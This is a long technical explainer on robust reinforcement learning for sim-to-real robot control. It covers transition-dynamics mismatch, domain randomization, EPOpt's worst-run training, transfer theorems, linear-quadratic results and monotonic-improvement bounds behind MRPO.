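# Training reinforcement learning policies to withstand changed transition dynamics

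## What happens when a policy meets dynamics it was not trained on?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The rule it learns is called its policy. Trial and error on a real machine is slow and can damage the machine, so engineers often train the policy in a simulator and then move it to the machine. The simulator is called the source environment, and the machine in its surroundings is called the target environment. The two never respond to actions in exactly the same way, so a policy that does well in the simulator can fail on the machine. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of methods that keep a policy's performance acceptable despite such differences.

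The source environment can be a real system rather than a simulator. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine et al., 2019) describes a factory that replaces a robot arm with one of slightly different specifications and still relies on the old control policy.

### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in a state s. The agent, the program that carries out the policy, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). The environment then moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities are the transition dynamics. For a walking robot, the state might be its joint angles and velocities, the action its motor commands, and the reward its forward speed.

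A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and if each reward is between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100. When a physical quantity such as mass or friction determines the dynamics, it is called an environment parameter, ξ, and J(π,ξ) is the expected return of policy π when the parameter is ξ.

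Two further functions break the return down by state. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the policy. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), with the sum running over all next states s'.

In the equation, a different P changes the values of actions and can change their order. The best action in the source environment may then no longer be the best one in the target environment, but a fixed policy will keep taking it.

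Many algorithms in this field are actor-critic methods, which train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values used to determine the direction in which to adjust the actor. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects new experience with the current policy and limits how much each update can change it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for random actions to keep the policy exploring. Neither accounts for changed dynamics. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library that puts 17 robust methods behind one interface, uses both as base algorithms.

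### Where the discrepancy comes from

Model discrepancy is the difference between the transition dynamics of the source and target environments. Some of it comes from wrong parameter values in an otherwise correct model, because mass, inertia and friction are hard to measure and drift over time. The rest comes from physics that the model leaves out. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists links that bend under load, batteries whose voltage drops when the motors draw current, worn parts, heat, and the small errors that build up when a simulator computes continuous motion in discrete steps. Contact between surfaces is especially hard to simulate. Simulators mostly treat bodies as rigid, and *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on a dexterous robot hand, adds that simplified surface meshes limit geometric accuracy. *Learning Robust Policy against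 Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (Kuang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) expresses doubt that a simulator can always represent wear and aerodynamic effects.

A model learned from data can also be wrong because the data is missing rare transitions. The simplest way to estimate P(s'|s,a), which Chi and colleagues describe, is to sample the same state and action N times and record how often each next state follows. If a robot slips once in a thousand steps, a hundred samples will contain no slip about 90% of the time, and the learned model will then give slipping a probability of zero.

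Simulator errors reduced the running speed of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a running policy with PPO. The real robot produced less torque than they expected, swung its legs more slowly and overshot its joint positions. They suspected joint friction and the limits on motor torque at speed. They recorded the robot, searched for eight friction and torque values that made the simulated motion resemble the recording, and trained again in the corrected simulator. The new policy sustained 5.2 metres per second, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. The corrected values account for only part of the gain, since the team also made small changes to the reward weights and credits its model of sensor noise as well. The corrected simulator still had no limit on how much power the robot could distribute,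 and the legs still swung more slowly on the hardware than in simulation.

System identification can correct a mismatch in dynamics, but it requires data from the target environment and some idea of which parameter is wrong. Robust training is meant for mismatches that remain after that correction or that nobody can measure beforehand.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) ran a cleaner experiment, though only in simulation, in *EPOpt*. They used TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, to train three policies for a one-legged hopping robot, with torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and then tested each policy on other masses with everything else unchanged. Even slightly different masses made the hopper fall over. Part of the explanation is that training selects whatever behaviour earns the highest return in the source environment, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. *Robot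 Learning from Randomized Simulations*, by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, describes this as overfitting to features that do not occur in the real world.

Errors also accumulate. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that closed-loop control amplifies any gap between training and deployment, because each unexpected state is the starting point for the next decision. For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. In the simulator it never falls, so its return is 100. In the target environment it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and earns nothing after a fall. Its expected return there is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, half its return in the simulator.

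### Errors in observations, actions and rewards

Observations, rewards and actions can also go wrong between training and use. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with three "disruptors": one alters the state and reward that the agent observes, one alters the action it chose, and one alters the environment itself. An observation error, such as noise from a camera, gives the policy the wrong input but leaves the true state and the transition dynamics unchanged. A reward error means that the score does not measure the task. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulated assembly task that counts an insertion as a success because the part reached the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

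Action errors are hard to separate from changed dynamics. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) study an adversary that either replaces the intended action with some probability or adds a disturbance to it. To the policy, both change the probability of each next state given the intended action, so both are changes in P(s'|s,a). But a change in dynamics, such as a heavier torso, need not correspond to any action error. Kuang and colleagues therefore treat action disturbance as only an occasional stand-in for unmodelled dynamics. Papers also classify actuator effects differently. Aljalbout and colleagues put motor lag and dead zones in a separate category, while *Physical AI* counts actuator delay and torque limits as part of the dynamics, which fits the MDP definition better.

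Across 273 test settings, Chen and colleagues found that the kind of shift a method claims to address did not reliably predict where it did well, so these labels may not help much in choosing a method.

### Measuring the difference

To state how far the target environment may depart from the source, one needs a distance between probability distributions. Two are common.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For example, a robot's foot might land either on a mark or 10 cm beyond it, with probabilities of 90% and 10% in the simulator and 70% and 30% in the target environment. The total variation distance is then 0.2.

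Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the same example, a fifth of the mass has to move 10 cm, so the Wasserstein distance is 2 cm. If the second landing point were only 1 cm beyond the mark, the Wasserstein distance would fall to 0.2 cm, but the total variation distance would still be 0.2.

When a simulator has no randomness, total variation distance can give a trivial error the same value as a disastrous one. If the simulated foot always lands exactly on the mark and the real one always lands a millimetre past it, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is one millimetre. The drawback of Wasserstein distance is that it requires a distance between states, so somebody must decide how many degrees of joint angle count for as much as a given joint velocity. Miller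 and colleagues used it for Spot, but on joint positions, joint velocities and actions pooled over whole runs, whereas theoretical work usually applies it to the next state after one state and action.

Aljalbout and colleagues define two gaps between simulation and reality. The dynamics gap is the average distance between simulated and real next-state distributions, and the performance gap is the absolute difference between a policy's expected returns in the two environments. A policy can transfer well across a large dynamics gap if its return does not depend on the part of the dynamics that is simulated incorrectly. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the aim of transfer as making the performance gap small. Taken literally, that aim is not enough, because a policy that fails equally in both environments has a performance gap of zero. Transfer should therefore be judged by the return in the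 target environment rather than by either gap.

### Three aims

When the target environment is unknown but belongs to some family of environments, the best policy is not obvious. Suppose there are three equally likely environments and two candidate policies.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average | Worst case | Average of worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 100 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 55 |
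| Policy Y | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

One aim is to maximize the average return, the mean of J(π,ξ) over the distribution of ξ. Domain randomization does this by training a policy across simulators with randomly drawn parameters. X has the higher average under the probabilities used here, but Y would if Environment 3 had a probability above 4/9. Averaging also lets high returns in some environments offset low returns in others, which may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that sometimes drops a box but is not for an aircraft.

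The second aim is to maximize the worst-case return, max_π min_ξ J(π,ξ). Robust MDPs take this approach, scoring each policy under the worst dynamics in a set of candidates. By this measure Y wins, with a worst-case return of 60 against 10 for X. The measure ignores how probable each environment is, so the choice of which environments to include can decide the result. If the set also contained an absurd environment in which every policy scores zero, X and Y would tie, and if it left out Environment 3, X would win.

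Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, lies between the ordinary average and the worst case. With α = 2/3 it is the average over the worst two environments, which is 60 for Y and 55 for X. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case, which is why Rajeswaran and colleagues call it a softer version of the max-min objective. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that CVaR can also be written as a worst case in which an opponent reweights the outcomes within a limit. In the example with α = 2/3, the opponent can multiply each probability of 1/3 by at most 1/α = 1.5. Against X it puts a weight of 1/2 on Environment 3 and 1/2 on one of the others, which again gives 55.

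The outcomes being ranked may be environments, each with its expected return, or single runs, each with the return it produced. *EPOpt* defines its objective over environments, but its algorithm ranks sampled runs, so an unlucky run in an easy environment can end up among the "worst".

### Fixed and changing discrepancies

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) distinguishes between static and dynamic transition functions. In the static case, one unknown transition function applies for the whole episode. The weight of a robot's torso, for example, stays the same throughout a run. In the dynamic case, the transition function may change at every step, as it could when a gust of wind lasts for only part of the run.

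The worst dynamic case is at least as bad as the worst static one, because an opponent who can change the dynamics at every step can also keep them fixed. It can be much worse. For example, a drone in a corridor might cope with a steady wind from either side but crash if the wind always turned towards the nearer wall. When the change is a different but constant mass, protecting against such an opponent makes the policy cautious about something that cannot happen.

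The two worst cases are equal if the policy looks only at the current state and the worst dynamics can be chosen separately for each state and action (an assumption called rectangularity). Without these conditions, the static problem is harder to solve. The best policy may then need memory, because an agent can work out from its first few steps how heavy its body is. Finding that policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

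Most people randomise a simulator once per episode. Muratore and colleagues find no rigorous theoretical justification for this, but they give a practical reason not to randomise at every step. If the cubes in a simulated stack changed size at each step, they would separate or overlap. Random forces are easier to apply continually, and some methods do that instead.

### What a guarantee may cover

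Papers on robust training often come with theorems, and these promise different things.

Some guarantees ensure that each training update does not lower the expected return, or a bound on it, in the environments considered. This is useful to anyone who has to stop training early, but a policy can improve at every update and still end up poor.

Other results concern the final policy. For an ordinary MDP with known dynamics, Chi and colleagues give the classic result that each round of value iteration, which recomputes all action values from the previous ones, multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the optimal values. Zouitine and colleagues prove a weaker result for their algorithm, which adds one bad environment at a time. They show that its value estimates must converge, but note that the limit may not be the true worst-case optimum.

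The third kind of result concerns how many observed transitions are enough to learn a policy whose value is within a chosen margin of the best. These results depend on how the data are collected. The simplest ones assume a generative model, from which the learner can request a sample for any state and action. A simulator can sometimes provide this, but nobody can place a physical robot in mid-stride, at a chosen speed and joint angle, several thousand times.

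## Is it enough to train on many randomised simulators?

Policies trained with domain randomization have worked on real robots without any training on the hardware. Success depends on which simulators the engineer includes and how often the policy trains on each. The theory covers fewer cases than the practice, because the most general proofs assume that one of the simulators matches the real environment.

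An early version randomised images rather than dynamics. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They hoped that, with enough variety in training, real images would be just one more variation to the network. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

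With dynamics, the procedure is:

1. Choose the environment parameters to vary and a range for each.
2. At the start of each episode (one run of the task), draw a value of ξ from the ranges and set up the simulator with it.
3. Run the current policy in that simulator and record what happens.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and go back to step 2.

Training aims to maximise the average return over the simulators drawn. The policy does not usually receive ξ as an input. A trick that works only because of one simulator's errors adds little to that average, because the next episode takes place in a different simulator.

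### A test on a real robot arm

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a seven-jointed arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 parameters over wide ranges. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter of its default value to four times the default, and joint damping from a fifth to 20 times its default. Most parameters stayed fixed within an episode, but the time between actions and the sensor noise changed at every step.

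The main policy was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of past states and actions. If the puck slides further than expected, the network can use this when choosing the next push. During training, the simulator supplied its true parameters to the critic but not to the policy, which would have to work without them on a real table. Training each policy took about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on 100 processor cores.

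| Policy | Randomised training? | Success in random simulators | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | Yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as extra input | Yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | Yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory | No | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of randomization, because the networks are otherwise the same. Even with so few trials, 8 successes out of 12 against none out of 10 is a large difference. The benefit of memory is less certain at these sample sizes. Simulated tests can also be misleading, since the policy in the bottom row succeeded in half the random simulators but never on the real arm.

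Peng and colleagues then retrained the recurrent policy with some of the randomization switched off. Success on the real arm fell to 64% when training used fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Sensor noise does not alter the transition dynamics, so part of the benefit of randomization here came from protecting the policy against bad observations.

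The policy still succeeded in 91% of trials with a packet of crisps attached to the underside of the puck, although the training simulations had not included one. However, those simulations varied puck friction widely, from 0.1 to 5, so the lower friction caused by the packet may well have fallen inside the training range.

### Setting the ranges

The range of simulator parameters can be too narrow to include the real environment, or so wide that it includes tasks no policy could do. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, ran into the second problem in a simulated moon-landing task where they varied only the strength of the main engine, at first between 6 and 20. Below about 8, the lander almost always hit the ground too fast whatever the policy did, and training that concentrated on those cases produced useless policies, so they raised the lower limit to 8.

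Wide parameter ranges alone can also make training difficult. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), from OpenAI, describes automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges during training. Training starts in one simulator, which the team calibrated by measuring the real hand. From time to time, the algorithm picks one parameter, sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range, draws the others at random, and tests the policy. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them and moves the end outwards if the average is above an upper threshold, or back in if it is below a lower one.

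The team compared automatic ranges with hand-chosen ones on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another. Each policy had ten runs on the real hand, and a run ended after 50 successes, a drop or a timeout. With the same training time and settings, the policy trained on automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes on the real hand, and the one trained on hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7. In simulation, the policy trained on automatic ranges averaged 40.5 and the other 42.5. The simulated test used the hand-chosen ranges, so it favoured the policy that had trained on them.

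A longer and larger training run with automatic ranges reached an average of 32.0 on the real hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* attributes the improvement to wider ranges, but the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer. A separate experiment in simulation gives better evidence about gradual widening. Policies trained on wide, fixed ranges from the start learned much more slowly than the policy whose ranges grew, and wider fixed ranges slowed learning more.

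Manually chosen ranges also go out of date. A policy from the team's earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when they ran it again after changes to the hardware and simulation.

### Why the average neglects hard environments

Suppose 95% of the simulators have a dry floor and 5% have a slippery one. Taking longer strides adds 2 to the policy's return on dry floors and subtracts 30 on slippery ones. The average return rises by 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.4, so training favours longer strides.

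Hard cases are even rarer when they require a combination of extreme parameters. If a robot struggles only when its mass, friction and motor strength are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, independent uniform draws will produce that combination in one episode out of a thousand on average.

But a policy can do badly in hard environments even when they are common in training. In the moon-landing task, weak engines make landing harder. With engine strength drawn uniformly between 8 and 20, a quarter of the episodes had a strength between 8 and 11, and the policy still failed on the weaker engines. Mehta and colleagues trained another policy only on strengths between 8 and 11, and it did better across the whole range. Skills learned with a weak engine apparently work with a strong one, but not the other way round. This will not hold for every parameter. A very light robot and a very heavy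 one may need different behaviour, so practice with one may not help with the other.

### Choosing simulators during training

In most tasks nobody knows in advance which parameter values are hard. Mehta and colleagues' Active Domain Randomization trains a second set of policies to find them. Unlike OpenAI's similarly named method, it keeps the outer limits of the ranges fixed and changes how often training uses values from each part of them.

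Between 10 and 15 small networks, the samplers, each propose a value of ξ. For each proposal, the main policy runs once in the simulator with those parameters and once in a reference simulator with default parameters. Another network, the discriminator, takes each state, action and next state and estimates which simulator they came from. A sampler gets a higher reward when its run is easier to recognise as coming from the randomised simulator. The samplers' update rule also encourages them to propose different values. The main policy learns only from the randomised runs, using the ordinary task reward.

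The reasoning is that a policy behaves differently where it performs poorly. In the moon-landing task, sampling was close to uniform for the first 650,000 steps and then shifted to strong engines. Once the policy could handle those, sampling shifted to weak ones. By the end of training, the policy did nearly as well as the one trained on the hand-picked range.

However, difference is only a proxy for difficulty. A lander with a powerful engine moves differently from the default lander even if it lands perfectly. Because the discriminator is given the next state, it might detect the changed physics even when the policy performs well.

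Mehta and colleagues also tested settings outside the training ranges. In a simulated pushing task, they trained with puck friction and damping between 0.67 and 1 times the default and tested at 0.5 to 0.67 times. Active sampling beat uniform sampling in all but one test region. On two tasks with a small real robot arm, five policies per method each attempted 25 goals in every setting. Active sampling matched or beat uniform sampling, with less variation between runs. The published comparison counts only steps in the randomised simulators, so it leaves out the extra reference runs. The evidence for the method is experimental, and there is no guarantee for the policy it produces.

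### EPOpt: training on the worst runs

The EPOpt algorithm of Rajeswaran and colleagues leaves the sampling distribution alone and changes which runs the policy learns from. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw N parameter values ξ₁, …, ξ_N from the current distribution.
2. Run the policy once in each of the N simulators and record the returns.
3. Find the return below which a fraction ε of the runs fall, and keep only those runs.
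4. Update the policy on the runs that are left.

The experiments used N = 240 runs. With ε = 0.1, training used only the worst 24 and discarded the other 216, aiming for a high conditional value at risk rather than a high average. With ε = 1, no runs are discarded and the method is ordinary domain randomization.

Discarding the better runs wastes simulation and can also hinder learning. TRPO, the update method used here, makes actions that led to high returns more likely. If it is trained on only the worst runs, it has few successes to learn from, and early in training it may have none. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable when they discarded runs from the start, so they used all 240 runs for the first 100 iterations and then switched to a smaller ε. The method also needs a good baseline, an estimate of the expected return that the algorithm subtracts from the actual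 return to tell whether a run went better or worse than usual. Without a good baseline, performance quickly collapsed after the switch.

They tested EPOpt on the simulated one-legged hopper from the torso-mass experiment, this time varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Torso mass had a mean of 6 and ranged from 3 to 9. The table gives returns over a grid of test settings.

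| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 3272 |
| All runs (ε = 1) | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3604 |
| Worst 10% (ε = 0.1) | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3396 |
| Worst 5% (ε = 0.05) | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 3083 |

Randomization alone nearly doubled the mean return. Concentrating training on the worst tenth of runs then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. The worst failures remained, with the 5th percentile still only 1618. Concentrating on the worst 5% instead lowered the mean further and improved the 5th percentile only slightly. Each update then used just 12 runs, which may be too few for a reliable estimate.

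The second task was the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the same kinds of parameter and found that the policy trained on the worst runs did well across the whole training distribution. They show this result only in a plot.

In another hopper experiment, the training simulators varied in friction, damping and inertia, but all had a torso mass of 6. The policy still coped with a broad range of other masses, though not as broad as when training had also varied mass. The paper calls mass an "unmodeled effect" in this experiment, but it is a mild one because changing the mass leaves the simulator's equations the same, while bending limbs or worn gears would change them.

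EPOpt can also refit its distribution of simulators to data from the target environment. After running the policy there, it applies Bayes' rule: the new probability of ξ is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of every observed transition under ξ,

P(ξ | data) ∝ P(ξ) × ∏ P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, ξ).

In practice, the algorithm tries many values of ξ, weights each by this formula and fits a new distribution to the weighted values. It then trains the policy again on the new distribution.

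Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this step on a hopper whose mass and friction were far from the values the initial distribution made likely. After five runs in the target environment, the return passed 2500, roughly enough to hop for a whole episode without falling. After 11 runs, the policy was good. They estimate that training TRPO from scratch there would take more than 20,000 runs. The counts of five and 11 leave out the simulated runs between refits, which is fair if only real runs are hard to get.

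However, the target was itself a simulator, and some value of the simulator parameters ξ described it exactly. When no value does, refitting can only find the closest match. It also has to try values throughout the parameter space, and the computation grows quickly with the number of parameters.

### What theory says about transfer

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove bounds on how much a randomised policy loses in the real environment. They measure the loss as the gap between the best possible total reward there and the policy's total reward, over H steps without discounting. The largest possible gap is H, so a bound is useful only if it grows more slowly than H. The main assumptions are:

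- **The real environment is one of the simulators.** Nobody needs to know which one.
- **Training finds the best policy.** Among all policies that can use the full history of states and actions, it finds the one with the highest average return when every simulator is equally likely.
- **No mistake is permanent.** In every simulator, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

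The last assumption holds for an arm that can always return to its starting position, but not for a hopper that falls and cannot get up. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H, in which case the policy is essentially useless.

The proof starts from a cautious policy that somebody could write by hand. It spends its first steps finding out which of M simulators it is in, then acts optimally for that one. Suppose its gap, meaning the return it loses relative to the optimal policy for that simulator, is at most C in every simulator. The randomised policy has the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most C. No gap can be negative, so its gap in any single simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most M × C. The factor M appears because a bound on the average still allows the policy to be optimal in M − 1 simulators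 and lose the whole M × C in the one that matches reality.

How large C must be depends on how easily the policy can tell the simulators apart. If every pair of simulators clearly differs in the outcome of at least one action in one state, the gap grows only with powers of log H. Without that condition, the gap is at most of order D√(M³H log(MH)). Ignoring the logarithm, this bound on the loss per step halves when the run is four times as long. No policy can do much better in general, because every policy has a gap of at least order √(DMH) on some set of simulators.

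These results require the policy to have memory. Suppose two simulators differ only in that one reverses the steering. A policy with memory can steer once, observe the result and adjust, but a policy without memory has to treat both simulators the same way and will keep losing reward in at least one of them. The recurrent policies of Peng and colleagues have the form the theorem requires, but EPOpt's policies do not, since they take only the current state as input.

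Parameters such as friction vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible simulators and the chance of drawing one that matches the real world exactly is zero. For this case, Chen and colleagues add the smoothness assumption that, in simulators close enough to the real world, the policy's return changes only in proportion to the distance from it. The bound now divides by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world.

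This explains in theory why unnecessarily wide ranges are harmful. Suppose all 95 parameters of the pushing task mattered, and "close" meant within the right half of each range. The probability of drawing a close simulator would be 1 in 2⁹⁵, and the bound would be far larger than H. The pushing policy worked anyway. Probably only a few of the parameters mattered much, and the theorem describes the worst case.

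The assumption about training is also too strong for neural networks. The averaging argument allows for some error. If the trained policy's average return is η below the best, its gap in any one of M simulators is at most M × (C + η). But nobody can measure η for a large network, because the best average return is unknown. The argument also doesn't cover a real environment outside the simulated set, because that environment's return is not part of the average.

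### Results for linear systems

More precise results exist for linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t.

Here x is the state, u the action and w the noise. The controller is also linear, u = Kx, and is chosen to minimise a quadratic cost that penalises large states and large actions. Engineers call this problem the linear quadratic regulator.

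Rare failures affect the average more here than in the slippery-floor example. If a controller fails to stabilise a system, the state grows without limit and the cost is infinite. The average cost is then also infinite if such a system has any positive probability, so minimising the average rules out controllers that fail even rarely. By contrast, a hopper that falls over loses only a limited amount of reward.

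*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies randomisation around a model learned from real data. The engineer runs N experiments on the real system, estimates A and B by least squares, and randomises within the region of uncertainty around the estimate. The resulting controller's excess cost over the best controller for the real system falls in proportion to 1/N. Once N is large, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

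Their general bound holds even if the real system is not among the sampled ones, provided the sampling distribution is centred on the estimate, which approaches the real system as data accumulate. The real system must still be linear, and the engineer must be able to observe its full state.

The sampled region must also be tiny, with a diameter of at most 1/(256‖P‖⁵), where ‖P‖ measures the penalty that even the best controller incurs on the real system. In this setting ‖P‖ is at least 1, so the diameter can't exceed 1/256, and with ‖P‖ = 2 the limit is 1/8192. By comparison, Peng and colleagues varied masses by a factor of 16.

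The bound is smallest when the distribution shrinks to a single point, so it gives no reason to randomise. Using a single point amounts to designing a controller for the estimated model as if it were exact, which achieves the same 1/N rate. Fujinami and colleagues expect randomisation to help when data are scarce, which they support with numerical experiments but leave to later work to prove. They do prove that robust control, which prepares for the worst system in the uncertain region, can start to work with less data. They expect it to be less efficient once data are plentiful, and it is hard to compute for large systems.

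Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, present an algorithm that searches for the controller with the lowest average cost over M sampled systems. Each iteration evaluates the current controller on every sampled system, solves one equation for an improved controller, and moves part of the way towards it. A small enough step keeps all M systems stable and lowers the average cost, unless the slope of the average cost is already zero. Under a further condition on the shape of the average cost, the algorithm converges to the best controller at a geometric rate.

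The algorithm has to start from a controller that stabilises every sampled system, which may not exist. Reversed steering is again the simplest example. In one system the state, a single number, follows x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t, and in the other it follows x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t − u_t. Under the controller u_t = Kx_t, the first system is stable only if K is between −2.2 and −0.2, and the second only if K is between 0.2 and 2.2, so no single K stabilises both.

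These guarantees apply only to the M sampled systems, so a real system outside the sample could still be unstable. Even within the sample, only the average cost is certain to fall at each step. The worst system's cost can rise if the other systems' costs fall by more in total.

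## Can the worst simulated environment be improved at every training step?

Training on the average over many simulators can raise the average return while the return in the worst simulator falls. *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents MRPO, a method meant to raise the worst-case return at every update without giving up much of the average. In simulated tests, MRPO usually beat domain randomization in the hardest environments. However, the proof of steady improvement relies on an assumption close to the result itself, and the algorithm used in the tests differs from the one in the proof.

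The theory draws on two older bounds, one for a change of policy in a fixed environment and one for a change of dynamics.

### Improving a policy in one fixed environment

TRPO, the update method used in EPOpt, comes from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. Before changing the policy from π to π', the algorithm has to predict whether π' will do better, but it only has experience of the states that π visits. The prediction uses the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better it is to take action a in state s than to follow π there. The predicted return is

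L(π') = J(π) + Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π'(a|s) A(s,a),

where ρ(s) is the expected number of visits that π makes to state s, with later visits discounted. This ignores the fact that π' will visit different states. Schulman and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

J(π') ≥ L(π') − [4γA_max / (1−γ)²] α².

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage.

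The penalty contains α² because the prediction goes wrong only when two small effects combine, and each is roughly proportional to α. The first is the probability that the new policy reaches states the old one would not have reached. The second is how much better or worse its actions in those states are, on average, than the old policy's.

Small changes can therefore guarantee an improvement. Suppose γ = 0.99, A_max = 1 and the predicted gain is 100α. With α = 0.001, the predicted gain is 0.1 and the penalty is about 0.04, so the return must rise by at least 0.06. With α = 0.01, the predicted gain is 1 and the penalty is about 4, so the bound does not guarantee an improvement.

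If π' = π, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side equals J(π). The policy that maximises the right-hand side must therefore have a return of at least J(π), so the return never falls when the maximisation is repeated. This is what "monotonic" means in MRPO's name.

Schulman and colleagues note that the penalty from the theorem would make the steps very small. TRPO replaces it with a limit on the average difference between the old and new policies, which allows larger steps but no longer guarantees improvement. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a limit on how much such a step can lower the return. PPO, which MRPO uses for its updates, simplifies TRPO further. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Jiang and colleagues both print the theorem's bound with a constant of 2 instead of 4, but this doesn't affect the algorithms, since none uses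 the theoretical penalty.

Even the exact version concerns only the expected return in one environment.

### What a difference in dynamics can cost

The bound for changed dynamics comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment from data and trains its policy partly inside that model. The model is never exact, so a policy's return in the model can differ from its real return. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018) gives a lower bound on the real return by subtracting a penalty for model error from the return in the model. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) derives a version of this bound that uses total variation distance.

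Suppose the same policy runs in two environments, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and at each step their next-state distributions differ by a total variation distance of at most g, averaged over the states and actions that occur in one of them. Both runs start from the same distribution of states. After one step, the distributions over states differ by at most g, after two steps by at most 2g, and after t steps by at most tg. If every reward is between −r_max and r_max, the expected rewards at step t differ by at most 2r_max tg. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

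|J(π,ξ₁) − J(π,ξ₂)| ≤ 2r_max g Σ_t tγ^t = 2r_max γg / (1−γ)².

With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and g = 0.01, the bound is 198. Returns always lie between −100 and 100, so a policy that earns 100 in one environment is only guaranteed to earn at least −98 in the other.

A gap of 0.01 can still cut the return from 100 to about 50, as in the earlier example of the robot with a 1% chance of falling at each step. The bound overstates this loss by a factor of four. A factor of two comes from allowing negative rewards, which the example does not have. The other factor of two comes from letting tg grow past 1, although a total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

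Janner and colleagues call their analysis overly pessimistic. Since errors accumulate over a run, they kept simulated runs short and started them from states the agent had actually visited. On the hopper task, increasing the run length from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Their solution needs data from the target environment, which is unavailable when a policy is trained only in simulation.

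If both simulators are deterministic and their next states always differ, even slightly, then g is 1 and the bound in the example becomes 19,800.

For deterministic dynamics, Luo and colleagues also give a bound that depends on how far apart the next states are. If moving the starting state by a distance x changes the policy's return by at most Lx, the difference in return is at most

[γ/(1−γ)] × L × (average distance between the next states).

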